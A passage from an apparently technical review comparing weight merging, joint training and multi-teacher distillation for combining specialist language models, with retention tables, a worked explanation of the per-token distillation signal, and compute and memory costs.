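| Gemma-2, pretrained (2B and 9B) | 96.9% | 74.7% |
| Gemma-2, instruction-tuned (2B and 9B) | 101.7% | 90.0% |
| Llama 3, pretrained (3B and 8B) | 93.5% | 74.7% |
| Llama 3, instruction-tuned (3B and 8B) | 92.2% | 86.4% |

Merges of the larger pretrained models keep more of the target skills but lose about a quarter of their general performance. This loss may come from the training recipe rather than model size, because the larger specialists were trained differently, with a higher learning rate that probably moved their weights further.

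The mean of these six benchmarks can hide a large loss in one ability. Several of the tests also expect short answers, so a merged model that has learned to give long explanations could lose points without having forgotten any facts.

He and colleagues suggest that joint models forget more because training on the target tasks overwrites useful features of the base model. If so, adding only part of the joint model's task vector to the base model would probably reduce the forgetting. MergeBench doesn't report results for this method, so it doesn't establish that merging several specialists is necessary to avoid forgetting.

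### How multi-teacher distillation works

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate another, the teacher. The multi-teacher version belongs in a comparison with merging because it can start from the same specialists and ends with the same product, a single model of the original size. It combines the specialists' behaviour, whereas merging combines their weights. In the procedure of Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MOPD*, all the specialists and the student start from the same fine-tuned model. Each training step then works as follows:

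1. The student receives a prompt whose skill category is known and writes an answer.
2. The specialist for that category reads the answer and calculates how probable it would have found each token at that point.
3. Training raises the probability of tokens that the specialist rated higher than the student did, and lowers the probability of those it rated lower.

The signal for each token is

signal = log(specialist's probability) − log(student's probability)

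If the specialist gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the student gives it 0.3, the signal is log 2, or about +0.7. If the specialist gives it 0.05 and the student gives it 0.5, the signal is about −2.3, which pushes the student away from that token more strongly. This feedback is much more detailed than in ordinary reinforcement learning, which typically gives one reward for a whole answer. Because the student writes the answers, it also gets corrections for its own mistakes, which it would rarely see if it only copied answers written by specialists.

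Ma and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 30 billion parameters, with specialists trained by reinforcement learning. They report the share of gain kept, measured from the shared starting model:

| Method | Mathematics | Instruction following | Software engineering | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 40% | 33% | 25% | 33% |
| Task arithmetic | 72% | 100% | 84% | 86% |
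| Joint reinforcement learning | 89% | 91% | 84% | 88% |
| Multi-teacher distillation | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Training one model on the three skills in turn kept 78%, with mathematics declining while the model learned software engineering.

Distillation's lead over joint training is less certain than the mean scores suggest. Most of it comes from software engineering, where the distilled model scores 50.4% on SWE-bench Verified and the jointly trained model scores 48.8%. Each model attempted the test's 500 tasks once, so the difference is eight tasks and could easily be chance. The gap between plain averaging and all the other methods is far too large to be chance.

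Like merging, this kind of distillation works best when the models share a recent ancestor. Ma and colleagues replaced the mathematics specialist with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student's score on AIME 2026 fell from 65.3% to 51.6%, below its starting score of 54.5%. With a second version of the training objective, which compares the specialist's 64 most probable tokens, the score fell to 0.4%. The larger model often gave low probabilities to what the student wrote, so the feedback was mostly negative. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible remedy, Δ-MOPD, which measures how a teacher's outputs changed during its own training and has the student reproduce that change. This is roughly what task vectors do for weights.

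Distillation can also favour some skills over others. *Open-MOPD* (2026) found large differences in how much of each skill a 3-billion-parameter student learned, even when every prompt went to the right teacher. A skill's influence depended more on the number of tokens in its answers than on the number of prompts, so skills with long answers dominated training. Large task vectors can dominate a merge in a similar way.

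In FusionEval, distillation preserves tool use far better than merging does, but much of this advantage comes from joint training. The student started from the jointly trained model, which already scored 63.7% on tool use with Qwen3-4B. Distillation raised that score to 66.1% and produced larger gains on AIME 2024 (from 49.1% to 59.6%) and IFEval (from 64.8% to 77.5%).

### Computing time and memory

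Calculating a merge is fast. On Qwen3-4B, task arithmetic takes 0.62 minutes in FusionEval, while multi-teacher distillation takes about 10.2 hours on 16 GPUs. On Qwen3-8B, distillation takes 12.8 hours. Sequence distillation, in which the specialists generate all the answers in advance, is slower, at 16.1 and 24.0 hours respectively.

The merging times leave out loading and saving the weights, and the distillation times leave out training the joint model that the student starts from. Neither includes training the specialists or searching for good settings.

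Searching for the best settings can take longer than the rest of the merging process. He and colleagues timed merging and tuning separately on Llama-3.2-3B. Plain averaging was the fastest method because it has nothing to tune, and TIES and DARE were the slowest because each has 30 combinations of settings to test. Localize-and-Stitch trains a mask to select which weights to transfer, but its total time was short because it needs no search. Large models also take longer to merge. At the speed Wang and colleagues report for the 72-billion-parameter model, making 30 TIES merges would take almost 25 hours of GPU time before any testing.

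Localize-and-Stitch and Fisher merging need about as much memory as full fine-tuning, so someone without enough memory to fine-tune a model can't use them either. Among the simpler methods, DELLA ran faster than TIES in FusionEval but needed 26.5 GiB of GPU memory instead of 16.7. Some methods also need training data. In MergeBench, Fisher merging, RegMean and the standard version of Localize-and-Stitch each use 1,000 examples from every specialist's training set.

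He and colleagues recommend starting with plain averaging, then trying task arithmetic or dataless Localize-and-Stitch if validation data are available. Someone who also has the original training data can try RegMean or the standard Localize-and-Stitch. This advice favors methods that save time and do well on the target skills, so TIES may still be worth its long search for a user who cares more about general abilities.

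The extra compute for distillation matters more to someone who downloads the specialists than to someone who trains them. With downloaded specialists, merging the weights takes minutes, while distillation takes many hours. *To Mix or To Merge* used 15,779 GPU-hours to train its specialists, and distillation added 1,452, or about 9%. The distilled model's mean score was 0.6 points higher than that of the best weight merge.

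### What AI laboratories do

He et al. (2025) wrote that developers still rarely used merging in their main training pipelines. Of the exceptions they list, Cohere's Command A is closest to MergeBench's set-up. Meta merged its Llama 3 models for robustness, not to combine separate skills.

By 2026, several laboratories were combining specialist models by distillation. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 as models developed using multi-teacher distillation. According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 are among those who used joint training.

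For MiMo-V2-Flash, a 309-billion-parameter model from Xiaomi, Ma and colleagues published the scores needed to measure retention. The last column is calculated from them.

| Benchmark | Starting model | Specialist | Distilled model | Share of gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 89.3 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 104% |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 76.9 | 82.6 | 84.4 | 132% |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 77.5 | 82.6 | 83.2 | 112% |
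| IFBench (instructions) | 55.4 | 68.9 | 66.7 | 84% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 67.8 | 74.2 | 73.4 | 88% |
| τ²-Bench (tool use) | 75.9 | 79.6 | 80.3 | 119% |
| τ²-Bench Telecom (tool use) | 92.7 | 95.0 | 95.3 | 113% |

The distilled model's lowest normalised accuracy is 97%, on IFBench, but it still lost 16% of the specialist's gain there. The comparison includes no weight merge or joint model of this size, so a cheaper method might have done nearly as well. The table also has no tests of safety or of languages other than English.

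Ma and colleagues give organisational reasons for training specialist models separately, and these apply equally to merging. Each team can choose its own training method and work at its own pace. If one training run fails, only that specialist's training has to restart, whereas a failure in joint training can force the whole run to restart.
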